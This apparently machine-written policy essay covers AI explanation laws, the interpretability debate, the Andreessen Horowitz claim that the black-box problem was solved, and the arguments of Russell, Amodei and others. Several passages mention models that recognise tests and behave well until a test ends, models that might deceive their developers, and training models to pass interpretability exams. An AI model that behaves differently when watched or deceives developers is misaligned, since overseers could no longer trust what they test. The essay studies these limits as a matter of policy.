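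Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Polis signed on May 14, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and insurance. A company that turns someone down has 30 days to provide a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can also ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the company does not have to disclose the model's weights.

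The legislators had dropped the duty to state principal reasons, but in August the attorney general's staff proposed restoring it. Under the Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the notice would have to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not. A company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. The staff also proposed that developers should, as appropriate, tell their customers how to determine "the reasoning and primary factors" behind an output, which seems to assume that someone will always know how.

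These proposals would change little for people refused a loan. A lender that sends the federal notice would only have to add some details about the system, the data and the applicant's rights. The proposals would matter more to people who had applied for a job or a flat, because federal law usually requires less in those cases.

The department issued a revised draft on October 6. Companies objected to other parts of it. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that companies should not have to give people their scores, since someone could use the scores to work out a model's logic. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published final rules, so the clause on companies that cannot explain their systems could still change.

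California's new rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that people there will be able to ask how a system processed their information to produce its output. But the rules apply only if no human is meaningfully involved in the decision, so a company can avoid them by adding a competent reviewer.

| Law | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Is a post hoc explanation enough? |
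|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to rejected applicant | Specific principal reasons | Yes, if accurate |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Company responsible for the decision to the person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied | Probably; a counterfactual may do |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to the organisation using the system | How to interpret the output | Probably |
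| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Provider of high-impact AI, under its own plan | Results, main criteria and data, where technically possible | Yes |
| China's data protection law | Company to the person affected, on request | Not defined | Probably |
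| Colorado's 2026 act | Company to the person turned down | The decision and the system's role; draft rules add principal reasons | Yes, if accurate under the draft rules |

### Do these duties forbid opaque models?

Laws that require explanations arguably rule out opaque models, because a lender that must give accurate reasons may not use a model if nobody can find out its accurate reasons. The CFPB said almost exactly this in 2022. Law firms have drawn the same conclusion from Colorado's August draft. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns employers that they will not be able to use a tool if its vendor cannot produce the principal reasons for an individual output. Amodei has similarly remarked that the law keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending.

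The counterargument is that companies can meet these duties with paperwork. Software can produce a list of factors for any model, however opaque, and the applicant has no way to check it. American lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor mattered. CFPB staff emphasized this in a 2020 blog post that described the rules as flexible enough to be compatible with AI. Two years later, the bureau used the same regulation to warn lenders against using black-box models.

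The argument for a ban fits the American rule better, because the rule requires accuracy. The paperwork reply probably describes practice better, because a ban on inaccurate reasons has little effect unless somebody tests them. Researchers at Stanford and the non-profit FinRegLab tested several commercial explanation tools on credit models in the early 2020s. Some tools identified the important factors fairly reliably, but none was best at everything. An honest lender can therefore often give reasonably good reasons for an opaque model's decisions, but nobody may notice if a careless lender sends out poor ones.

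A regulator could narrow the gap without looking inside the model. Suppose a bank has told 1,000 applicants that low income was the main reason for their refusal. An examiner could raise the income on each application, run the model again and count how many scores improve. If only 300 did, the bank would need to account for the other 700. The test is imperfect, since a factor can matter in combination with others, but it is easy to run and would catch the worst cases.

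A rule that examiners enforced this way would be much narrower than a ban on neural networks. A bank could keep an opaque model if it could describe the model's behaviour accurately, but it would have to give up a model that behaved too erratically for any short list of reasons to be true.

### Due process or interpretability research

Most of these duties rest on the idea that a person who loses something important should be told why and have a chance to object. US courts applied this idea to the government before Congress applied it to lenders. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required officials to offer a hearing before ending someone's welfare payments, and to state their reasons and the evidence they relied on.

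France's 1978 data protection law gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing when its results counted against them. The EU's 1995 data protection directive included a right to know the "logic involved" in automated decisions, and the GDPR, adopted in 2016, kept the phrase. LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of machine learning models, appeared the same year, so a right that dates from 1978 can't have been based on progress in explaining neural networks.

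None of the drafters or judges appears to have relied on evidence that accurate explanation was technically possible. They hardly needed such evidence for the points systems of 1976. Later lawmakers kept the duty to explain as the models changed, and the Colorado attorney general's staff proposed that companies bear the risk if the duty could not be met.

Claims that AI systems are opaque had some influence on the AI Act. They reach the second of the four levels, because they are a stated reason for the policy. European lawmakers might well have written Article 13 anyway, since a bank needs instructions for any AI system it buys, even one that is not a black box. The right to an explanation in Article 86 comes more from the GDPR than from these claims.

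South Korea's act is the best candidate for the third level, because its operative clause allows for what nobody can yet explain. If a claim that AI is opaque led to that wording, the claim weakened the duty. The wording may also be ordinary legal caution, and only the parliament's records could show who asked for it. Either way, the duty depends on the state of the research, so South Korean companies will owe people fuller explanations as methods improve, without any change in the law.

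## Testimony that the black-box problem had been solved

Most explanation laws don't address whether anyone can explain a neural network accurately. In late 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, said that the industry had already solved the black-box problem. It made this claim in an open letter to President Biden, a statement to US senators and evidence to the House of Lords, each time arguing against restrictions on open-weight models.

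The claim was false, and two of its signatories later admitted this. There is no evidence that it persuaded the lawmakers. The Lords committee quoted the firm on competition but still described the models as black boxes.

### The same sentence in three documents

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the letter followed within days. The engineer Colin McNamara (2023) wrote about the letter in *Open Source AI* on November 3 and said he had signed it. He objected that the order's broad definitions would stifle open-source AI.

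The other signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Martin Casado, one of its general partners. The programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, also signed. Meta published the weights of its models, so it had a direct interest in the outcome.

Casado repeated the claim on December 6, at the eighth of the nine private forums that Chuck Schumer and his colleagues held for senators. That forum covered risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios".

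The evidence to the House of Lords is harder to date. The inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, gives a deadline of September 5, 2023, which was before the letter. But Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* that the evidence came after the letter, so the committee probably accepted it late.

| Document | Date | In whose name | Key words |
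|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter to President Biden | By November 3, 2023 | Andreessen, Horowitz, Casado, LeCun, Carmack, Cowen and others | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" |
| Statement to the Senate forum | December 6, 2023 | Casado | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" |
| Evidence to the House of Lords (LLM0114) | Probably between November 2023 and January 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Same as the letter |

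In the letter and the Lords evidence, the firm described the supposed problem as logic that is "not transparent". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) instead told senators that safety advocates think the reasoning behind a model's conclusions is not "explainable". Under the loosest official definitions, a bank can make its model explainable by providing a table of SHAP scores. A generous reader might therefore take Casado to mean only that software can list the important inputs behind any output.

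That reading is not very convincing. LIME and SHAP were six or seven years old by then, so they were hardly recent. Casado was also writing about a model's reasoning, which a list of inputs does not reveal. Neither he nor the firm, in its letter, said which advances they meant.

The three documents should count as one claim, because the firm seems to have worked from a shared draft. Casado warned the senators about America's "dynamic with China" and its place as a "technological beacon". The same passage appears in Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, with the West and the United Kingdom in place of America. Both documents also include the sentence about black boxes, reworded for one of the two audiences.

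### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado argued against prohibiting or inhibiting open-source AI, first on grounds of safety. He wrote that thousands or even millions of people look through open-source software line by line and quickly find its flaws, and that this makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

This is a good argument about ordinary software, because programmers write the code and other programmers can read it. If an open-source email program secretly sends passwords to a stranger, somebody can find the line that does it. But an open-weight model consists mostly of numbers that nobody wrote. If a bank's model treats applicants differently because of their names, no line of code shows it.

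The black-box objection is a serious problem for Casado's comparison because the public cannot read published weights the way it reads code. Casado mentioned the objection and answered that the industry had solved the problem. If it had not, most of the line-by-line checking he described could not happen.

Even if the claim had been true, it would not have ensured "the integrity of open source code models", as Casado put it. Someone would still have had to inspect each model and each altered copy, and deal with any faults. The same advances would have helped companies inspect their closed models, so they would have given little reason to prefer open ones.

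A more modest version of the argument is sound. Published weights let outsiders study a model in ways that a chat window does not. Civil society groups made this point to the US Commerce Department in their *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024). They cited research by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that auditors with access to a model's inner workings can run stronger attacks on it, retrain it and "more thoroughly interpret" it.

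This claim is only that an auditor with the weights can learn more than one without them, which may still not be enough. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, for example, depended on Gemma-3's published weights but only partly explained the model.

Casado also argued that restrictions would entrench large companies, shut academics out of research and weaken America against China. These arguments do not depend on the false claim that the models are understood. The firm often made the first argument without the others. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, it wrote that the true purpose of AI regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter competition. Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that big companies had bent the rules in their own favour.

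### Replies and admissions

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". He was disputing a claim of success in his own field, which a researcher looking for credit would have been tempted to let stand, though he might seem to have an interest in the dispute because his employer sells closed models.

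People at competing companies described the state of the research similarly. In 2024, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on sparse autoencoders, called it quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Yudkowsky and Soares cite similar acknowledgements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A demonstration from late 2024, a year after Casado's statement, shows how far the field still had to go. Many chatbots at the time answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI auditing laboratory, looked at which parts of a small Llama model were most active when it made this mistake. Some were associated with the September 11 attacks, and with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

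Yudkowsky applauded a fix for a language model's wrong answer about decimals because he had never seen anyone directly debug a model's thinking before. He noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program. Such a fix would not have been an achievement if the black-box problem had been solved in 2023.

Carmack and Casado both later admitted that the statement was wrong. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue." Casado acknowledged the error when people pressed him. The admissions probably came in the first half of 2024. *Lies and deception*, an article published that year by Garrison Lovely and the journalist Shakeel Hashim, says that Casado had retracted the claim several months earlier but still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter page. Neither Casado nor the firm responded to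 their request for comment.

Carmack's explanation is believable and rather worrying. The letter's influence depended partly on its signatories' technical reputations, and an official could reasonably have assumed that someone like Carmack had checked a technical sentence before signing the letter.

Nobody seems to have corrected the official record. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no signatory who contacted either government. The UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's reports and letters runs to the end of October 2024 and contains nothing from Andreessen Horowitz, though the firm could have written privately to the committee's staff. Casado's statement on Schumer's Senate website still includes the original sentence, with nothing to indicate that he has withdrawn the claim.

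### How the Lords used the firm's evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on February 2, 2024. The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, and its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. It was therefore in a good position to spot a false technical claim.

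The committee clearly read Andreessen Horowitz's submission, since it cited the firm in at least six paragraphs, on subjects such as losing commercial advantage to countries with different values, the danger of closed models dominating the market, and regulatory capture. It quoted the firm's warning that governments must not let large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel". It also cited the firm among those who thought that worries about human extinction were distracting from more immediate risks.

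The committee, unlike the firm, considered the black-box problem unsolved. It explained in paragraph 13 that people typically call a model's process a black box because they cannot always trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. In paragraph 22 it listed "interpreting black-box processes" among the unsolved difficulties, and said it was therefore unclear how quickly anyone should use language models where the stakes are high. It thought some improvement in interpretability was highly likely within three years. Later in the report it called the models "poorly understood".

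The committee was particularly concerned about essential services. It warned that if a model connected to the water or electricity supply failed suddenly, its black-box processes could make the failure extremely difficult to fix. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, had told the committee that civil aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. After a British air traffic control failure in 2014, for example, engineers found the bug within 45 minutes. McDermid did not believe this sort of analysis was possible yet for language models.

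In its conclusions, the committee also cited the models' opacity as a reason for caution. It said that a language model for the British government's own use could be valuable if developers could resolve problems with reliability, ethics, security and interpretability. It considered it too early to use language models in critical infrastructure or the legal system. The opacity claim therefore reached the second level of influence in the committee's report, as one of several stated reasons. The solution claim did not reach the first level, because the committee never mentioned it.

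The committee gave the firm part of what it wanted on open models. It recommended that the government make competition an explicit policy goal and avoid rules that would stifle low-risk open models. It also thought that banning highly capable open models entirely would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. But it asked the AI Safety Institute to review how far it was safe to publish some models' code, weights and training data, which it would have had much less reason to do if it had believed Casado's claim.

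The committee did not say why it ignored the claim. It may have judged the claim false or overlooked one sentence in 900 pages. Its citation of the firm does not show that it accepted everything in the firm's submission.

### The Senate and the Commerce Department

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 invited participants besides Schumer at the December forum. They included Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Aleksander Madry, who then led OpenAI's preparations for serious risks. Any of them could have told the senators that Casado was wrong, but the forum was private, so it is unknown whether anyone did.

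The senators' roadmap of May 2024 endorsed funding for research on explainability, which suggests that they did not believe the problem was solved. But they used the word "explainability" so loosely that this is not certain.

The executive order that prompted the letter told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of publishing models' weights. It did not ban open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) began the consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

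In its final report that July, the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was close to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted, so the claim that the black-box problem had been solved could most plausibly have mattered here.

But the agency's conclusion does not depend on the firm's claim. The agency mainly asked how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. If a criminal could learn nothing from an open model that he could not find with a search engine, restricting the model would achieve little, even if nobody understood how it worked. It is unknown whether officials gave the claim any weight.

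### Whether the laboratories' publicity was to blame

Casper, whose research on audits supports the sound version of the firm's argument, thought that AI laboratories might be partly to blame for the false version. He raised the issue in May 2024, when Anthropic announced the features it had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet.

A few weeks earlier, Casper had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He judged that the paper fulfilled three of them. Anthropic had found features that were relevant to safety, for example, but had not shown that its method could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing techniques. Casper admired the experiments but objected to the way Anthropic presented them, with sweeping summaries and many promotional posts from the company and its staff. He suspected that this sort of publicity had already led to the claim,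 in at least one policy memo, that mechanistic interpretability was solved.

Several readers took him to mean the Andreessen Horowitz statement and thought he was being unfair to Anthropic. One pointed out that the company had been clear about how much remained to be done. Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability work, had told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", and the paper discussed its limitations. Another reader said that Andreessen Horowitz was lying to governments, not falling for hype.

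Casper conceded that these points were basically fair, but he still wanted to know where the misconception came from. He thought statements like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to it.

The dates give Casper's argument little support. The Claude 3 Sonnet results appeared six months after the letter to Biden, so they cannot have caused it. Anthropic had published earlier results in October 2023, before the letter, but they came from a tiny one-layer model. Someone would have had to misread them very badly to conclude that the whole industry had solved the black-box problem. Nanda's view that the claim went beyond any reasonable misinterpretation also counts against blaming a press release.

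The readers had the better argument in this case. An honest misunderstanding could explain the original sentence, but not why the firm left it in the official record after Casado had withdrawn it. Only the firm's drafts, or an account from whoever wrote them, could show what the "recent advances" were supposed to be.

Casper's broader worry is still reasonable. In the same remark to the New York Times, Olah said that what had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock". An expert would take that as a comment about one technical obstacle, but a lobbyist could leave out the first half of the sentence and give a very different impression.

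### A weaker claim in 2026

By 2025, defenders of open models no longer needed to claim that the black-box problem had been solved. In America's AI Action Plan, the White House encouraged open-weight models while also saying that the inner workings of frontier systems were poorly understood. Researchers were also setting more modest goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team no longer aimed to understand models completely.

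In July 2026 Andreessen Horowitz signed another open letter defending open models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Fortune (2026) reported about 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage saying that open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards" and improve the models over time.

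This claim is much easier to defend than the 2023 sentence. Researchers can examine a model's behaviour without understanding its reasoning, and if they have the weights, they can do so without the developer's permission.

The claim about safeguards is more doubtful. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic did not sign, opposes banning open models and has called such bans protectionist and ineffective. But he told Fortune (2026) that he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. Anthropic sells closed models, but Google DeepMind gave the Lords a related warning in 2023 that people can get around any safeguard once a model is openly available.

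## Interpretability as an argument for and against regulation

On December 6, 2023, the senators at Schumer's forum on AI risk received two incompatible written accounts of neural networks. Casado, who was arguing against regulation, wrote that the industry had solved the black-box problem. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was arguing for regulation, wrote that the networks' internals are "largely impossible to understand" (Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*).

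People have drawn opposite conclusions about regulation from similar premises. If nobody understands the models, governments might restrict them, or might decide that they don't yet know enough to write sensible rules. If understanding is improving, governments might pass laws that use that progress, or leave the problem to the companies.

| | For regulation | Against regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody understands the models | Restrict them or slow them down until somebody does | The science is too young to support rules |
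| Understanding is improving | Require companies to use it, or buy time for it | Companies will deal with the problem themselves |

None of the four conclusions follows from the state of the research alone.

### Making developers prove safety

Russell had made his case at greater length that July, at a Senate hearing where Bengio and Amodei also testified. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that language models may have picked up goals from the human writing they imitate, and that nobody can find out what those goals are, despite hundreds of papers on attempts to probe the models. He compared mechanistic interpretability to neuroscience with better instruments.

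He also warned that good performance can be misleading. His research group had studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent.

Russell concluded that developers should have to show that their systems meet safety criteria before releasing them, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and sandwiches do. He would keep this requirement even if developers could not meet it.

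This assumes that a developer can't show that a system is safe without understanding how it works. Medicines are a counterexample. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because they have good evidence of its benefits and dangers, although nobody is sure how it works. Russell could reply that a drug trial resembles the way patients later take the drug, and that a drug can't recognise a trial. People use language models for almost anything, however, and some recent models often identify a situation as a possible test.

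A second gap in the argument is that not understanding a system is not evidence that it is dangerous. How much proof a government should demand depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. Russell acknowledged a related problem, that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence.

He therefore proposed basic rules under which regulators would take an AI system off the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people. Regulators could enforce much of this by watching what systems do. In December he went further and asked for proof, before release, that a system would not do these things. A strict reading of that demand would probably keep every large language model off the market, since nobody can prove this about a large neural network.

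Amodei also wanted legislation. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he urged the senators to act against risks from systems that even their creators might not understand. But in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked for a requirement that new models pass safety tests during development and again before release, a more practical demand than proof.

He admitted that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", far behind the testing of cars and aeroplanes. He proposed funding research on measurement, preferably through NIST, while making the tests compulsory. He thought that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

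Amodei's main concern was that within two or three years models might help people make biological weapons. An evaluator can test for that ability by giving the model relevant tasks, without examining its internals. He mentioned that interpretability might someday help with longer-term risks.

### Too early for rules

A year later, opponents of regulation used the same phrase about infancy. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in an August 7, 2024, letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

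Lofgren's main complaint was about liability. She argued that developers did not yet have the standardised evaluations needed to judge with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm", and that the bill would have held them to guidance from NIST and industry that did not exist. Twelve days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California Democrats, told the speaker of the state assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that researchers in the field disagreed even about definitions.

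Neither letter mentions interpretability. Lofgren wrote about standards, benchmarks and evaluations, and her complaint could still have applied if researchers had understood how a model worked but had not agreed on how to test it.

On the day of Lofgren's first letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Lofgren thought the safety science was poorly understood, and at least one of the four professors, Russell, thought the models were just as poorly understood.

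The case for delay depends on the science having time to mature before anything terrible happens. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate. NIST had already published a detailed draft, and the bill referred to outside standards so that its requirements could change with them. He cited Amodei's 2023 testimony as evidence that developers themselves recognised the danger. Amodei had also called the science immature in that testimony.

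Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave a sharper answer at a Senate hearing that September (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). AI companies often say that the science is too young for any regulation. Toner paraphrased them as admitting that they don't know how their systems work or how to keep them from causing massive harm, and asking for trust while they compete for profit. On this view, the state of the science is at least as good a reason to delay building the systems as to delay regulating them.

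Lofgren still had a good point about liability. A company cannot reasonably be confident of passing a test that nobody has designed, and NIST's draft was not a settled standard. But that is a reason to drop or postpone particular clauses, whereas she wanted the legislature to put the whole bill aside. The science does not need to be mature for whistleblower protections, which she supported, or for public reporting, on which she and Eshoo later welcomed an amendment.

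Toner's suggestions for Congress included both kinds of measure, along with research on measuring AI, independent audits, more technical expertise in government and clearer liability. Of these six proposals, the audits would depend most on better science.

Lofgren and Eshoo wanted to control the physical tools people would need to make weapons. This is a sensible approach for pathogens and chemicals, because regulators understand laboratory equipment much better than they understand language models. It would not help against cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

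### The House of Commons: test the outputs

Members of the British parliament who accepted that AI models were opaque still looked for a way to regulate them. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2024, lists 12 challenges for governments and describes the black box challenge as perhaps the most far-reaching.

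The committee reasoned that public policy and the scientific method both rely on seeing the reasons for a conclusion and testing whether they are sound. This may be impossible with a neural network, even if its predictions are very good. The usual safeguard is to have a person supervise the system, but it may be too complex for that person to supervise effectively.

The committee concluded that regulators should accept "the impossibility of total explainability" and give priority to testing and verifying what models produce. It said they should also try to establish how a model arrived at its outputs, even though they could rarely be certain.

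In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its chair, Greg Clark, gave the example of bias. He said that people may not be able to detect a bias from the way a model is built, so they should check whether its outputs have unacceptable consequences. An auditor could check a lending model this way by submitting paired applications, much as Villani had proposed for recruitment websites, even if nobody at the bank could explain the model.

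The committee's advice is good for loans, where an auditor can invent as many realistic test cases as necessary. It is less reliable for detecting deception, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. The approach also requires access to the models. Committee members worried about reports that the AI Safety Institute had struggled to get access to developers' unreleased models, and they wanted the next government to name any company that refused.

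The committee also went beyond its evidence when it recommended accepting that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable". One of its main sources, the interim international report, stated only that researchers "currently cannot" explain how models reach their outputs. Three months earlier, the House of Lords committee had thought some improvement highly likely within three years. Regulators need to test outputs whether or not models become explainable, but a minister who believed they never would would have little reason to fund interpretability research.

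The government responded in January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, ministers promised to consult on "highly targeted" legislation for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, and to give the institute a basis in law. Wiggin does not report any response to the recommendation on black boxes, so it is unclear whether it had any effect.

### Buying time

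In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

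He proposed that companies, universities and non-profits have more people work on interpretability, and that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also proposed that the United States restrict chip exports to China so that democracies could gain a lead of one or two years and use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

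Amodei's own figures make the last proposal look inadequate. He bet in April 2025 that the research would take five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. If powerful systems could otherwise arrive in 2027, democracies that used up a full two-year lead would delay them only until 2029. The plan therefore works only if the research goes faster than he was willing to bet on, or if AI develops more slowly than he feared. He replies that success is not all or nothing, because each advance makes it possible to find more problems. That is reasonable, but the international reviewers still called the techniques unreliable in February 2026.

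A lead also gives no extra time unless the leading companies agree to wait. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that they would, because AI is so valuable. He thought a slowdown might be just barely possible if someone found truly compelling evidence of danger, and that interpretability was the most likely way to find it. The argument is therefore partly circular, because interpretability researchers need a slowdown to finish their work, but the slowdown may not happen until they have produced results.

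A government could also require interpretability tests directly. Amodei opposed this in a 2025 essay because the methods were undeveloped, but his comparison of interpretability to a hidden exam suggests a problem that would remain even if they matured. Such an exam is informative only as long as developers don't train the model to pass it, and a legal pass mark would give every company a reason to do so. A duty to disclose what a company looked for and found would create less of this pressure.

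Concern about opaque models can also lead to calls for research but not for restrictions. The American Enterprise Institute article that criticised the Action Plan's gaps in July 2025 welcomed cutting red tape. It called for a "dedicated national effort" on interpretability, arguing that if the United States was going to deploy AI faster, it also had to understand it faster.

### Leaving it to the companies

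Casado is the clearest example of someone arguing that technical progress made rules unnecessary, but he claimed that the problem was already solved and later withdrew the claim. A more careful speaker could start from the true premises that researchers are getting better at finding faults in models and that companies want reliable products, and conclude that companies will use the new methods without a law.

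Amodei's essay offers some support for this, though he does not draw the conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that highly value explanations. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in interpretability themselves.

However, customers may not pay for the kind of understanding the public needs. A bank would pay for a tool that explains why a model refused a loan. It has much less reason to pay for evidence about whether the same model would deceive its developer or help someone make a pathogen. A company that found such a fault might release the model anyway if fixing it would take months and a rival was about to launch.

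Defenders of the voluntary approach can point out that Anthropic studied the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though no law required it to. This is a fair point about Anthropic, but a law would matter more for companies that would not do such studies on their own.

Better interpretability methods also make a legal requirement easier to justify, since it would cost companies less and regulators would learn more from it. Whether progress strengthens or weakens the case for regulation therefore depends on what companies would do without a rule.

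### Policy without interpretability

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that Amodei was backing the wrong research. Their AI Frontiers article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), opens with Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It states that mechanistic interpretability has "failed to provide insight into AI behavior" despite years of effort, because of a flawed basic assumption. It also says that policymakers and the public tend to assume interpretability would be good, while experts increasingly disagree about its value.

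Hendrycks and Hiscott were writing about research, but their argument implies that governments should not make safety rules depend on a breakthrough that may never come. This is not a case against regulation, and an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's centre had co-sponsored SB 1047, which did not rely on anyone understanding how a model works internally.

The sceptics' verdict on the science is too harsh. Anthropic's experiment with state capitals, for example, gave researchers some insight into a model's behaviour. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) also disagreed with the sceptics. He called the pace of innovation "incredible" and saw a fast-growing number of successes. Potts works in the field and was writing for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic.

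The policy conclusion can rest on the weaker claim that interpretability methods are not yet reliable, which most researchers would accept. It also assumes that other methods are good enough, which is doubtful if models increasingly recognise tests. Legislators can avoid committing to either kind of method by stating what a developer must demonstrate and letting it choose how. A company could then use behavioural tests now and add internal evidence when it becomes convincing.

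### The black box as an excuse

Other critics think companies benefit from calling AI a black box. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argues that the label makes AI seem more mysterious than it is and draws attention away from things companies could disclose. "Interpretability is not transparency," he writes. Companies know what data they trained on, how they assessed that data, and what hidden instructions (the system prompt) they give a chatbot.

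Salvaggio's best example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth about the universe. Salvaggio writes that Grok was a standard language model that got its distinctive character from a line in the system prompt, which told it to give "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. The company can publish the prompt, so finding this out doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Salvaggio adds that the activists who first complained about black boxes in bank lending were asking about data and decision-making processes, not the mathematics of neural networks.

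Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a similar case in a 2026 conference talk. According to a forum post, *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message*, she argued that companies seem to deliberately blur the line between what nobody can know and what they know but withhold. The post's examples of withheld information include unpublished safety research, the results of attempts to make a model misbehave, and internal monitoring logs.

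The distinction is right, and it supports disclosure laws regardless of how interpretability research is going. The accusation about motives is harder to establish, because showing that a company talked about black boxes to avoid questions would take internal documents. Amodei's essay is not a good example, since he calls the lack of understanding alarming and asks for a disclosure law. Salvaggio himself accepts that Amodei describes the technical problem accurately.

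Disclosure would not solve that problem either. A bank could publish its training data and system prompt, and the applicant might still not learn why the model refused her. Salvaggio plays this down when he writes that whatever is most common in the training data is most common in the output. That is little help in predicting how a model will respond to a situation its training data did not contain.

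### Motives and effects

Advocates' words can show how much their position depends on a claim about interpretability. Amodei described his three proposals as "good ideas in their own right" and wrote, "We should do all of them anyway." He had long supported chip export controls because he wanted democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, so he would probably have supported them even if researchers had already understood the models.

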